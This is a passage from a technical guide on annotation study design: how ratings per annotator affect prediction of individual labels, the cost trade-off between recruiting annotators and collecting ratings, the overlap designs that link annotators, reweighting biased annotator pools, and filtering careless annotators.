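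Knowing who the annotator was improved prediction on every dataset, but the gain did not consistently rise with the number of ratings per annotator (T). It was larger on MD-Agreement, with 66 ratings per annotator, than on GoEmotions, with 2,576. The datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of T, so the researchers also built smaller datasets from each one and ran about 3,000 trials on them.

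In all, 1,670 of the trials varied the number of annotators. In those with 18 or fewer annotators, the percentage gain in F1 over the text-only model had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of ratings per annotator, 0.18 with the size of the small dataset used and 0.16 with the number of annotators. With more than 18, no correlation was significant. However, only GoEmotions and the Reddit verdicts seem to have supplied trials with that many annotators, so this is weak evidence about large pools of annotators.

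The correlation of 0.42 also partly reflects differences between the seven datasets, because these trials varied the number of annotators, not the number of ratings from each. In another 1,260 trials, the researchers fixed the number of annotators, usually at 14, and increased everyone's ratings in steps of 10%. The correlation between ratings per annotator and the gain was 0.47, and on most datasets the gain levelled off after a couple of hundred ratings per person.

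A correlation of 0.47 means the number of ratings per annotator accounts for about 22% of the variation between trials. Some of that may be due to the total amount of data, since collecting ten times as many ratings from each of 14 people also makes the training set ten times as large. The text-only model is trained on the extra data too, which should cancel part of this advantage.

The gain also took longer to level off than the simplest theory predicts. Its formula implies that, at ρ = 0.1, 81 ratings per person are enough to explain 90% of the variance in people's overall tendencies. The models may have gone on to learn how each person reacts to particular kinds of text, or they may learn less efficiently than the formula assumes.

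Better predictions for individuals didn't always give a better majority label. On HS-Brexit, adding the user token raised the score for individual labels by nine points. But the most common predicted label for each tweet scored 72.2 against the true majority label, compared with 72.7 for the text-only model.

### Comparing busy and occasional annotators

In October 2026, Lowmanstone and colleagues instead left the number of ratings per annotator unchanged and tested whether algorithms predict annotators with many ratings better than those with few. They used 46 English datasets and 15 algorithms, cutting the largest datasets down to 10,000 texts and 500 annotators. For each dataset, they hid 5% of the ratings, trained every algorithm on the rest, and calculated its average squared error for each annotator. They divided the errors by the square of the rating range to make them comparable across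 scales. On a scale from 0 to 100, for example, being wrong by ten points gives an error of 0.01.

They then fitted a regression:

error = baseline + b₁ × disagreement + b₂ × sparsity + b₃ × log(1 + hidden ratings).

Disagreement is the average share of other annotators who gave the same text a different rating. Sparsity is the share of texts the person didn't rate. Both are measured in standard deviations from the dataset's average. Each combination of dataset and algorithm has its own baseline, called a fixed effect, so the regression compares annotators only with others in the same dataset.

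Prediction error was 0.025 higher (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement. Sparsity had no clear effect, with error only 0.001 higher (95% interval −0.001 to 0.003) for each standard deviation increase.

Some of the effect of disagreement is inherent in the task, because predictions pulled towards the usual answer are less accurate for annotators who give unusual ones. One of the 15 algorithms, for example, predicts the average of the other ratings of the same text. A high disagreement score can also come from either sincere minority opinions or carelessness, and no algorithm can predict random clicks.

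Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement. This would probably make labels easier to predict, but it could do so by removing the differences between people that the predictions are supposed to capture. They also suggest that withholding ratings for privacy is unlikely to make predictions about a person much worse, but they warn that they did not test this by removing anyone's data.

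### Why the two studies disagree

The results may conflict partly because occasional annotators differ from frequent ones. Sarumi and colleagues shortened the records of the same people, while Lowmanstone and colleagues compared different people. If people who rate thousands of items work faster and less carefully, their ratings will be harder to predict, which could hide the benefit of their longer records. The regression adjusts for disagreement, which only partly captures carelessness.

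The studies also measured success differently. Most of the error in predicting a single rating does not depend on how accurately the model estimates the person's tendencies. The table shows this for a yes-or-no label with ρ = 0.1 and half of all answers yes, when the prediction uses only the person's shrunken average.

| Ratings from the person | Expected squared error | Share of the possible personal gain |
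|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0% |
| 9 | 0.238 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.229 | 85% |
| 200 | 0.226 | 96% |
| Unlimited | 0.225 | 100% |

The formula predicts that increasing a record from 50 ratings to 200 lowers the error by only 0.003, which is at the edge of the interval that Lowmanstone and colleagues report for sparsity. A real benefit of that size could look like no effect in their regression. Sarumi and colleagues measured the gain over a model given no information about the individual annotator, which makes the same benefit easier to see.

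The regression also gives more weight to annotators with more hidden ratings, since their average errors are more reliable. Someone who gave 20 ratings has about one hidden, and someone who gave 2,000 has about 100. The results therefore depend more on people with long records, for whom Sarumi and colleagues found that further ratings add little. Annotators with more training ratings also have more hidden ratings, so adjusting for the number of hidden ratings may remove some of the measured benefit of a longer record.

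Fitting a straight line for sparsity makes small differences in short records hard to detect. The difference between five ratings and 50 should matter a great deal, but in the full MD-Agreement dataset it is less than a third of a standard deviation. The logarithm of the number of training ratings would fit the expected curve better.

Of the 46 datasets, 28 can barely test whether more ratings per annotator improve prediction. In eight, every annotator rated every text, so sparsity varies only because of which ratings the researchers happened to hide. In ten others, the average annotator gave 1.7 ratings, and in another ten, 4.4. But these 28 datasets contain only about a fifth of the hidden ratings, so they can't explain the result by themselves.

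Another possibility is that the algorithms made little use of each person's ratings. Two of the 15 ignore the person and predict either the text's average rating or the dataset's average. Five others give each annotator a separate output layer, a method that did worse than the text-only model on ConvAbuse and ArMIS in the earlier study. But Lowmanstone and colleagues repeated the regression six times, leaving out a different family of algorithms each time, and the results barely changed. The most likely explanation is therefore that more ratings per person do help, but too little to detect in raw error when most people have already given plenty.

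### An experiment that could settle it

A researcher could test this by randomly choosing how many of each person's ratings a model sees. DICES-350 would work well because its 104 annotators all rated the same 350 conversations, so nobody had an easier set. The researcher could set aside 50 conversations for testing, then pick half of the annotators and randomly assign each to keep 5, 20, 80 or all 300 of their other ratings. The remaining annotators would keep all of theirs, so the model would still learn plenty about the conversations. Repeating this with new random assignments would show how well the model predicts the same person's ratings after seeing different numbers of them.

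The researcher should report both the raw error and the gain over a text-only model. If the gain grows with the length of the annotator's record while the raw error barely changes, the choice of measure explains much of the conflict. If neither changes, the algorithm isn't using the annotators' records. The experiment should include several algorithms, one of which ignores the annotator, since its errors should be the same at every record length.

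Shortening everyone's records at once, as Sarumi and colleagues did, would show how much of the gain comes from having more data in total. To test whether busy annotators differ from occasional ones, the researcher could cut some of the long records in MD-Agreement down to 20 ratings. If the model predicts these annotators as well as it predicts those who gave only 20, differences between busy and occasional annotators are not the cause of the gain.

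### Putting more of a person's ratings in a prompt

Developers can also vary how many of a person's past ratings a language model uses by changing how many appear in the prompt. Sorensen and Choi gave a 12-billion-parameter model extra training, then compared prompts containing one past rating with prompts containing as many as would fit. They also tested the same model without the extra training. The table shows the error in predicting individual ratings, so lower is better. For irony and inference, the error is the share of labels the model got wrong, and for sarcasm and paraphrase, it is the average distance from the person's rating as a share of the scale.

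| Task | Ratings in a full prompt | Always the most frequent label | No extra training, full prompt | Trained, one rating | Trained, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | about 16 | 0.316 | 0.336 | 0.305 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm | about 29 | 0.239 | 0.192 | 0.185 | 0.156 |
| Paraphrase | about 35 | 0.362 | 0.129 | 0.216 | 0.119 |
| Inference | about 29 | 0.345 | 0.243 | 0.321 | 0.270 |

More ratings in the prompt reduced the trained model's error on every task, by 45% for paraphrase, 16% for sarcasm and inference, and 5% for irony. The paraphrase task asks people to rate the similarity of two questions from −5 to 5, and a few examples can show how someone uses the scale. Ignatev and colleagues, who gave language models ten ratings from each person, noticed that one of the four paraphrase annotators used zero much more often than the others. The models usually reproduced this pattern,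 and never predicted zero for two annotators who rarely used it.

Irony has only two labels, so there is less of a personal scale to learn. Without extra training, the model did worse on irony than always predicting the most frequent label, even with 16 of the person's ratings in its prompt. Training on the dataset helped more than the personal examples did. The model seems to have needed to learn how people in general judge irony before a small number of one person's ratings could help much.

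The comparison may understate the value of the examples. The paraphrase prompts include an identifier for each annotator, and the training data contain 400 ratings from each of the four annotators. A trained model may therefore have learned an annotator's habits even when the prompt shows only one rating. The paraphrase and inference tests also have only 50 items each. The experiment tests only two prompt sizes, one rating and a full prompt, so it doesn't show where the benefit levels off.

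Prompts that hold about 30 ratings leave out much of a longer record. Another entry in the same competition did better than Sorensen and Choi's on paraphrase and inference, with errors of 0.080 and 0.124. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, that system used a BERT-based model and treated each person's judgement of a text as a separate training example, so it could learn from all 350 to 400 ratings from each annotator. The systems also differ in other ways, so the length of the records may not fully explain the result. Sorensen and Choi did better on irony and sarcasm, which had hundreds of annotators with much shorter records.

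Choosing the examples carefully made less difference. Ignatev and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten of a person's ratings in the prompt. Its error on irony was 0.294 when they picked similar texts and 0.300 when they matched the person's usual mix of labels. On sarcasm, the errors were 0.175 and 0.172.

### Predicting people who are absent from the training data

All the results so far concern annotators whose ratings the researchers used in training or placed in the prompt. Deng and colleagues also tested their annotator vectors on new people, training on 70% of the annotators in each dataset and testing on the other 30%. The table shows how many percentage points the vectors added to the accuracy of a text-only BERT model. In the "Humor" dataset, annotators judge which of two texts is funnier, and in CommitmentBank they judge how certain a speaker is of a claim.

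| Dataset | Average ratings each | Gain for known people | Gain for new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Agreement | 60 | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| GoEmotions | 2,361 | 6.9 | −0.9 |
| Humor | 133 | 3.9 | −0.8 |
| CommitmentBank | 24 | 3.4 | −0.5 |
| Sentiment | 41 | 13.1 | −3.1 |

The vectors improved predictions for known people on all five datasets but, unsurprisingly, did not improve them on any dataset for new people, whose ratings the model had never seen. Performance for new people mostly fell only slightly, but on sentiment the annotation embedding, which averages the vectors for a person's labels, lowered it by almost seven points. The largest gain for known people was also on sentiment, where the average annotator had given only 41 ratings. A few dozen ratings per person can evidently be very useful on a task where people differ strongly and consistently.

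*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether demographic information can substitute for a record of an annotator's ratings. The study used data from 2,614 annotators who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The average annotator gave about 350 ratings on the safety task and between 41 and 50 on each of the other four. The researchers trained Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, on four versions of each dataset. One version contained only the text, and the others added the annotator's age, gender, race and education, an identifying number, or both. They trained the model on each version 30 times, from different random starts.

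When the test contained new texts rated by known annotators, demographics improved the predictions, and the annotator's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no difference. When the test contained new annotators, neither helped noticeably.

Demographics seemed to help predict ratings from annotators seen in training because they sometimes identified an individual, as an ID number would. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the model can learn her habits under that description. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this by comparing people who had a unique combination of characteristics with people who had a common one. Demographic information mainly helped with the unique combinations and gave no consistent or substantial gain for the common ones.

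For known annotators, the identifying number also helped the model predict the spread of ratings, especially for texts that people disagreed about. The evidence on demographics is also mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite work by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while identifying numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone.

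A few ratings can be enough to adapt a model to a new person. In *More Similar than Dissimilar*, Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025) trained a model to predict how people rate the emotion in recorded speech, with a separate output layer for each of 1,998 annotators from one dataset. For each new person in other datasets, they found the known annotator whose layer best predicted that person's first ratings, then used that layer to predict the rest without further training.

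The table compares this with averaging all 1,998 layers and with picking one at random. It covers two of the three datasets because the third has only four usable annotators. Activation is how energetic the speech sounds, and valence is how positive it sounds. The scores are concordance correlations, which equal 1 when the predictions match a person's ratings exactly.

| Method | MSP-Improv, activation | MuSE, activation | MSP-Improv, valence | MuSE, valence |
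|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar known annotator | 0.415 | 0.367 | 0.329 | 0.458 |
| Average of all known annotators | 0.369 | 0.293 | 0.333 | 0.446 |
| Random known annotator | 0.287 | 0.211 | 0.235 | 0.283 |

Finding a similar annotator clearly improved predictions of activation. For valence, it worked about as well as averaging everyone's ratings. Combining the similar annotator's ratings with the average might predict better than either alone, for the same reason that a shrunken estimate predicts better than a person's own mean.

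Tavernor and Mower Provost also varied the number of ratings used for matching from 5 to 30. With about 15 to 20 ratings, most results came close to those from the full record, which averaged 42 ratings in MSP-Improv and 104 in MuSE. That is far fewer than the couple of hundred ratings in Sarumi and colleagues' experiments, presumably because the model only has to choose among rating habits it has already learned. With very few ratings, some of the 1,998 known annotators will match a new annotator well by chance.

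The matches were fairly stable. Across 30 runs with different training data and random starts, the choices for a typical new person in MSP-Improv or MuSE were about as varied as an even split among six or seven known annotators. The runs shared much of their data, which would make them more likely to produce the same choice. How well a layer predicted someone's first ratings correlated only moderately with how well it predicted their later ones (0.27 to 0.54).

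*L2CU* matches new people to groups of annotators instead of to single annotators, using their labels for items with known correct answers. The validation set for one ten-category photograph dataset contains 200 images, which is many more than 20 ratings. The method suits tasks where people make characteristic mistakes better than tasks where their opinions differ.

### Choosing what to hold out

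Different test data can therefore make the same method look useful or useless. Suppose 100 people each rate the same 100 items. Setting aside 20 people and 20 items divides the 10,000 ratings into four blocks:

| | 80 training items | 20 new items |
|---|---|---|
| 80 known people | 6,400 ratings for training | 1,600 ratings to test new items |
| 20 new people | 1,600 ratings to test new people | 400 ratings to test both at once |

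Testing the model on known people and new items shows whether it can predict how its existing annotators would rate more material. Sorensen and Choi's competition used this test, with the same annotators throughout. Testing the model on new people and known items shows whether it can extend existing labels to a wider population. A developer who wants to predict how new users will react to new material needs the block of 400, where both the people and the items are new.

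Lowmanstone and colleagues hid scattered ratings from the training block, which is an easier test. The model is trained on other ratings from the same person and usually on other people's ratings of the same item. It can often do well by copying the ratings others gave that item, which makes the person's own record seem less important than it would be for new items.

The same four blocks can show how many ratings the model needs from a new person. The researcher trains the model on the 6,400 ratings, then shows it 0, 5, 20 or 80 of each new person's ratings of the training items. Each time, the researcher tests it on the same 400 ratings of new items. Any demographic information should also be tested this way, because the model can't use a unique profile as an ID for someone it has never seen.

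New items must also differ enough from the training items. Tavernor and Mower Provost held out whole recording sessions, but actors in two of their datasets performed the same scripts in different sessions. A model could therefore memorise which lines sounded positive, and the researchers think this is why models retrained on those datasets predicted valence so well. Replies from one conversation, or near-copies of one tweet, could cause the same problem.

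Averaging the error over all ratings gives more influence to annotators who rated more. Averaging it within each person first counts everyone equally, but the scores of people with few test ratings become very noisy. Many studies avoid the noise by dropping those people. Tavernor and Mower Provost removed everyone with fewer than 30 ratings, and Sarumi and colleagues kept only the most active Reddit commenters. This makes the scores more reliable but excludes the people needed to test how well prediction works with few ratings. Grouping annotators by how many training ratings they have, and reporting the average error for each group, keeps them in the results.

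Clean blocks are harder to get from a sparse table. In the Stanford toxicity data, five people rated all 20 comments in each batch. If those five rated nothing else, holding out their batch also removes them from the training data, so the test can't separate the difficulty of predicting ratings for new comments from that of predicting ratings by new people. Holding out a few comments from every batch keeps the annotators in the training data, but leaves fewer than 20 training ratings from anyone who completed only one batch.

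## Planning the collection under a budget

The shape of a rating table limits what anyone can test with it later, so a team should settle the shape before buying the first rating. A sensible order of work is:

1. Name the target: a population average, the spread between people, the label distribution of each item, or predictions about individuals.
2. Run a small crossed pilot.
3. Estimate the variance components, and from them ρ.
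4. Find out what a recruit costs and what a rating costs.
5. Choose R and T.
6. Decide which annotators rate which items.
7. Check the ratings as they arrive.
8. Release them with a persistent identifier for each annotator.

### Running a pilot

Suppose a team has $2,000 to estimate what share of the labels a population would give to a large collection of comments would be "toxic". Recruiting an annotator costs $3, which covers platform fees and the time spent reading instructions, and each rating costs $0.10. A pilot in which 20 people rate the same 30 comments would cost $120.

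A pilot estimate of 0.1 for ρ from only 20 people has a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.22. The pilot also shows how long a rating takes, how many people quit halfway and which instructions confuse them.

Ratings from a similar earlier project can sometimes replace the pilot. Household surveys offer a method, because their planners face much the same choice: interviewers can visit more villages or question more people in each. A village corresponds to an annotator and an interview to a rating. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, work backwards from the design effect of a previous survey:

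ρ = (design effect − 1)/(T − 1).

A survey in Cambodia with 33 women per area had a design effect of about 1.8 for a question on contraception, so ρ was about 0.025.

If each person in the earlier project rated a separate random set of items, the team can also estimate the variance between people from the variance of their averages. Baker and colleagues do this by subtracting the part due to chance, which is the variance within a person divided by T, the number of trials per person. In their gambling data, the variance between people is 0.16² − 0.47²/100, or about 0.023.

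### The best workload for an average

Let c₁ be the cost of a recruit and c₂ the cost of a rating. An annotator who gives T ratings costs c₁ + c₂T, so a budget B pays for B/(c₁ + c₂T) annotators. Dividing their ratings by the design effect gives

effective sample size = B × T / [(c₁ + c₂T) × (1 + (T − 1)ρ)].

The budget divided by this number is the price of one effective rating, which multiplies out to

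c₁ρ + c₂(1 − ρ) + c₁(1 − ρ)/T + c₂ρT.

Only the last two terms depend on T. One falls as T grows, because each recruit's cost covers more ratings, and the other rises, because the team pays for ratings that mostly repeat the same person's leanings. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

T* = √((c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

Pettersson and Sisouphanthong trace the formula to Kish's 1965 work in *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*. The formula doesn't include the budget, so a team with more money should hire more annotators and keep the workload per annotator unchanged.

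With a cost ratio of 30 and ρ = 0.1, T* is √(30 × 9), or about 16. The table shows what $2,000 buys at several workloads. The variance column gives the standard error of the estimated variance between people, assuming that each person rates a separate random set of comments. It uses the bell-shaped population from earlier, where the true variance between people is 0.025. The next column shows how many labels each comment would receive if the team spread the ratings over 200 comments.

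| Ratings each (T) | Annotators (R) | Effective sample size for the average | Error in the variance | Labels per comment, 200 comments | Weight on a person's own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 645 | 645 | – | 3 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 526 | 2,480 | 0.0031 | 21 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 435 | 2,780 | 0.0024 | 35 | 0.64 |
| 36 | 303 | 2,420 | 0.0023 | 55 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 154 | 1,410 | 0.0027 | 77 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 87 | 830 | 0.0034 | 87 | 0.96 |

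With one rating per annotator (T = 1), nearly all the money goes on recruitment. At T = 200, the team gets over 17,000 ratings, but they estimate the average only about as precisely as 830 independent ratings would. The margin of error for the average is about 1.9 points at T = 16 and between three and four points at T = 1 and T = 200.

Other targets call for more ratings per person. Giving a person's own ratings a weight of 0.8 requires T = 36 whatever the prices are, because the required T depends only on ρ. The variance between people is also easiest to estimate at around 30 ratings each. For the label distributions of 200 comments, T = 200 gives the most labels per comment, but the same 87 people then supply all of them, so an unusually strict group would push every distribution in the same direction. A team with several targets could reasonably choose T = 36, which reduces the effective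 sample for the average by 13%.

Halving or doubling T* reduces the effective sample by only about a tenth. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong describe a survey in Laos that interviewed 15 households in each village. For questions with ρ = 0.1, interviewing six households would have been optimal in urban areas, but the design was still 82% as efficient as the optimal one.

The pilot's uncertainty about ρ therefore has little effect on the choice of T. The best workload would be about 24 if ρ were 0.05 and about 10 if it were 0.22, and choosing 16 would lose only about 4% of the effective sample in either case. But the effective sample itself would be about 4,000 at the lower ρ and 1,600 at the higher, so a team that must reach a fixed precision should plan for the higher ρ.

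The cost of anything each annotator does once, such as a demographic questionnaire or control questions, belongs in c₁. Five control questions at $0.10 each raise c₁ to $3.50 and T* to about 18. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong point out that planners can measure costs in working time instead of money, which helps when the annotators are salaried staff. They also warn that a survey has many questions, each with its own ρ, so no single workload is best for all of them.

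A low price per rating may also be unrealistic. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) paid participants $7 to rate 26 comments, about $0.27 per comment, and asked ten questions about each one. The median participant took 49 minutes, which works out to $8.57 an hour. At that rate, $0.10 pays for 42 seconds of work.

### Deciding who rates what

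R and T determine the number of ratings but not which annotators rate which comments. The table below compares four ways of assigning comments to annotators, each costing about $2,000. The first three use 432 annotators with 16 ratings each.

| Scheme | Comments | Labels per comment | Comments that two annotators share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 16 | 432 | 16 |
| Fixed batches (27 groups of 16 people) | 432 | 16 | 16 within a group, none between groups |
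| Random, partly crossed | 432 | 16 | 0.6 on average |
| Pool of 378 with 16 ratings each, plus a panel of 20 with 100 each | 432 | about 19 | 0.6 within the pool, 4 between pool and panel, 23 within the panel |

The crossed scheme makes annotators easy to compare, but 16 comments are too few to represent a large collection well. Fixed batches are the simplest to run and cover many more comments. But each group's peculiarities affect a whole batch, which is partly why Pandita and colleagues needed up to five times as many ratings once they took the batches into account. Random assignment spreads each annotator's peculiarities over comments with different sets of raters, but it requires software that can assign comments one at a time.

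How many comments to use depends on the measure. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested 15 budget settings for predicting how a panel would label many items. Spreading labels evenly across items worked better than concentrating them on fewer items at every setting, and the difference was significant at 14 of them.

The panel of 20 gives the team long records without making everyone rate 100 comments. It costs $260, and the remaining 378 people still provide an effective sample of about 2,420 for estimating the average. Giving everyone 36 ratings would provide the same effective sample, but with the panel, the estimate for each of the 20 members puts a weight of 0.92 on that person's own record. Panel members can also rate some comments twice to show how consistent they are. Because the panel has only 20 people, the pool is still the better guide to how tendencies vary across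 the population.

A panel can also connect annotators who never rated the same comment. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) describes a method that requires the frequency of each combination of labels for each pair of annotators. When a pair has no items in common, two designated annotators label some of the items that each member of the pair labeled. The method then calculates the missing frequencies from those involving the designated annotators. The calculation assumes that annotators err independently once an item's true class is fixed, which suits factual labels better than opinions.

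### Why annotators must overlap

Suppose one batch of comments gets 70% "toxic" labels and another gets 50%, and the two groups of annotators have no comments in common. The comments in the first batch may be more toxic, or the people who rated them may be stricter. Kennedy and colleagues use a model that shows why more ratings can't settle the question. For two neighbouring points on a rating scale, it sets

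log odds of the higher label = comment's score − annotator's severity − question's difficulty − difficulty of that step.

In their model, severity means reluctance to give the higher label. If the score of every comment in a batch and the severity of everyone who rated it both rise by one, every predicted rating stays the same, so the difference between unconnected batches can't be identified from the ratings alone.

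Randomly assigning people to batches helps, because the groups then differ in strictness only by chance, but those differences can still be large. With ρ = 0.1 and half of all answers yes, the average tendencies to say yes in two random groups of 16 typically differ by about six percentage points, and in two groups of five by about ten. These differences largely cancel out in a population average over many batches, but they matter when the team wants to rank comments or compare annotators across batches.

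Two annotators who rated no items in common can still be compared through a third. If Ana and Ben share some comments, and Ben and Cem share others, Ben's ratings allow a comparison between Ana and Cem. To check a whole table, you can start with one annotator, add everyone who shares an item with them, and repeat for each person added until there is no one left to add. Anyone left over belongs to a separate group. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues advise checking these connections before interpreting any estimate of severity.

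A subset of a connected table can be disconnected. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analyses 142,030 marks from a clinical examination for doctors. The full data connected all the examiners, but the data from two consecutive rounds alone split into 19 separate groups. Anyone who filters a published dataset should therefore check again that it is connected.

Connecting all the annotators through shared items is necessary but not sufficient, because error accumulates over long chains of comparisons. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, each of 99 people rated four pieces of music, sharing two with the previous person and two with the next. The last person's pieces linked back to the first's, forming a ring. This design connects everyone with very few ratings, but if all ratings are equally noisy, a comparison between people on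 opposite sides of the ring has about five times the standard error of a comparison between neighbours.

A common set of items can link annotators without a chain of overlaps. *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* describes a spoken-English test in which every rater scored the same six benchmark tapes as well as their usual share. Kennedy and colleagues used a similar design with 11,143 annotators. Each annotator rated 26 comments, six of which came from a reference set. The other 20 were in groups of four, and the team placed each group in four different batches so that the batches also overlapped. Estimates of the annotators' severity had a reliability of 94%, presumably helped by the ten questions on every comment.

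Linking items use ratings that could have covered new material, and in that project they took 23% of the ratings. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, conclude that the common set is the best choice when most of the work to be scored gets a single rating. They find that the pattern of overlap makes little difference when two raters score everything. Individual standard errors were slightly lower when raters shared many cases with two colleagues than when they shared one case with each of many colleagues. That may not hold for a long ring, where comparisons between raters far apart in the ring are the weak point.

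With a small pool of annotators, a team can list every possible pair and assign items to each pair in turn. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* extends this procedure to sets of three or more. Ten annotators make 45 pairs, which is manageable, but 432 annotators make over 93,000.

A team comparing AI systems can also deal with strictness by giving one rater every system's output for the same input, so that a harsh rater affects all the systems alike. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) strongly recommend this for translations of the same document in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They studied nearly 140,000 of professional translators' ratings of machine translations, simulating repeated evaluations and measuring how often all the significant differences between systems in one evaluation would point the same way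 in another.

Riley and colleagues also recommend one rating per item, to cover as many documents as possible, but they warn that other tasks may need more. They recommend, less strongly, subtracting each rater's mean from that rater's scores and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. This can help rank systems, but it erases differences in strictness between raters, so a team studying annotators should keep the original scores.

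### Signs of trouble

The formulas assume that the annotators come from the right population, pay attention and apply the same standards throughout. The team can look for most violations of these assumptions while ratings are still coming in.

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative pool | Annotators' age, education or politics differ from census or survey figures, and those groups label differently |
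| Careless annotators | Wrong answers to control questions, implausibly short times, one label throughout, or many changes on repeated items |
| Fatigue or drift | With items in random order, early and late ratings differ in speed, label rates or consistency |
| Dominant contributors | A few identifiers account for much of the table, and the result changes when everyone counts equally |
| Missing overlap | The connection check leaves some annotators in separate groups |

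### A large pool from the wrong population

Recruiting more annotators doesn't correct a biased sample. Suppose half the population calls 40% of comments toxic and the other half calls 60% toxic, so the true average is 50%. If two-thirds of the annotators come from the more lenient half, the estimate will settle at about 46.7%, however many people the team recruits. With an effective sample of 2,780, the margin of error is 1.9 points, so the confidence interval would usually exclude the true average.

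In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) use a correction from survey research. Each annotator's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. In the example, the weights are 0.75 for the lenient group and 1.5 for the stricter one. PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication) scales these to 1 and 2, then duplicates every label from the stricter group in the training data.

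The tests of PAIR used 3,000 tweets and simulated annotators. Half of the simulated population was less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and half was more likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points. The balanced training set had six labels per tweet from each half. An unbalanced set had six from the lenient half and three from the stricter half, and PAIR copied those three labels.

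For offensive language, a model trained on the unbalanced labels predicted probabilities further from the human shares, and the error grew as the two types of annotators differed more. PAIR reduced the error to nearly that of the balanced set. F1 scores hardly differed between the sets, so a team that checked only F1 would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was much rarer, PAIR didn't clearly help, although it looked more promising on tweets on which the original annotators had disagreed.

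This was a favourable test because the simulated people differed only in what PAIR adjusted for. Real annotators may be unusual in ways nobody recorded, such as being willing to read abuse for small payments. Weighting can reduce this bias only if it uses characteristics that affect both people's willingness to annotate and the labels they give. Eckman and colleagues recommend first identifying those characteristics, then collecting data on them from annotators and matching it to good population figures.

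Copying labels also adds no information. In the PAIR example, nine labels per tweet become 12 rows, but by the usual survey formula they carry only about as much information as eight equally weighted labels. More is lost when the pool is very unbalanced. If 90% of 435 annotators come from one half of an evenly divided population, weighting to correct the imbalance leaves the equivalent of about 157 equally weighted annotators. Recruiting to quotas from the start is usually better, if the platform can find enough people in each group.

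### Careless annotators and sincere dissenters

Carelessness is hard to detect when each annotator gives only a few ratings. Suppose a team checks how often each person agrees with the majority, and a careful annotator agrees 80% of the time. The standard error of the observed agreement rate over T ratings is √(0.8 × 0.2/T), which is 0.13 for ten ratings, 0.10 for 16 and 0.04 for 100.

With ten yes-or-no ratings each, removing anyone who agrees with the majority on half or fewer would remove about 3% of careful annotators and miss 38% of random clickers. With 100 ratings each, a cutoff at 65% makes each mistake in about 1 in 1,000 cases or fewer. But a longer record can't show why someone disagrees. A sincere person who agrees with the majority 60% of the time would fall below the cutoff almost as reliably as a random clicker.

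Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on DICES-350 and on a survey of 207 crowd workers. Other checks had already identified 15% of the annotators in DICES-350 and 19% in the survey as spammers. Each filter scores annotators using only their labels, mostly by how well they agree with others, and the researchers removed the lowest scorers first.

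On DICES-350, two of the filters did slightly better than removing nobody, and the best results came from removing 2% to 4% of annotators. On the survey, no filter did better than removing nobody. Removing more than about 5% moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators, and the filters often removed people who merely disagreed.

Most spammers had label patterns like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. A filter based on agreement can miss the ones who repeat an answer, because someone who always chooses the most common label agrees with others fairly often. However, identical answers were already treated as a sign of spam in DICES-350, so the repetition is partly a result of how spammers were identified.

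Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence from outside the ratings, such as working times and control questions with known answers. Someone guessing at random passes five yes-or-no control questions only 3% of the time. The correct answer should be "yes" for some controls and "no" for others, or a person who always clicks "no" could pass them all. The answers should also be obvious, since a contestable control question would again filter out annotators for their opinions.

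Giving annotators the same item twice is another way to check for spam, but inconsistency alone is weak evidence of it. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) cites an examination of 17 crowdsourced sentiment datasets in which no self-agreement score was above 0.8 and some were below 0.5, where 1 is perfect. A strict cutoff on self-agreement would have removed many ordinary workers.

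### Long sessions and dominant contributors

At about 40 seconds per rating, 16 ratings take 11 minutes and 200 take more than two hours. People may tire in a long session, and they also learn. In the gambling task, participants favoured the bad decks for roughly the first 20 choices and the good decks for the last 40. When Baker and colleagues kept the choices in order, the power to detect any preference fell almost to zero at around 60 choices per person, because the early and late preferences cancelled out. Averaging ratings from a long annotation session could similarly mix a beginner's standard with a more practised one.

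The previous item can also affect a rating. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lets a rater's severity depend on the quality of the case just scored, so that an average essay might get a lower mark after an excellent one. If all annotators see the items in the same order, this affects the same items every time. Giving each annotator a separate random order spreads the effect across items and also lets the team compare early and late ratings fairly.

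Breaks and shorter sessions are the obvious remedy for fatigue, but some annotators won't return after a break or between sessions. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes choosing who labels each item based partly on annotators' estimated mood and fatigue. Its annotators were simulated, so its tests can't show how quickly real people tire.

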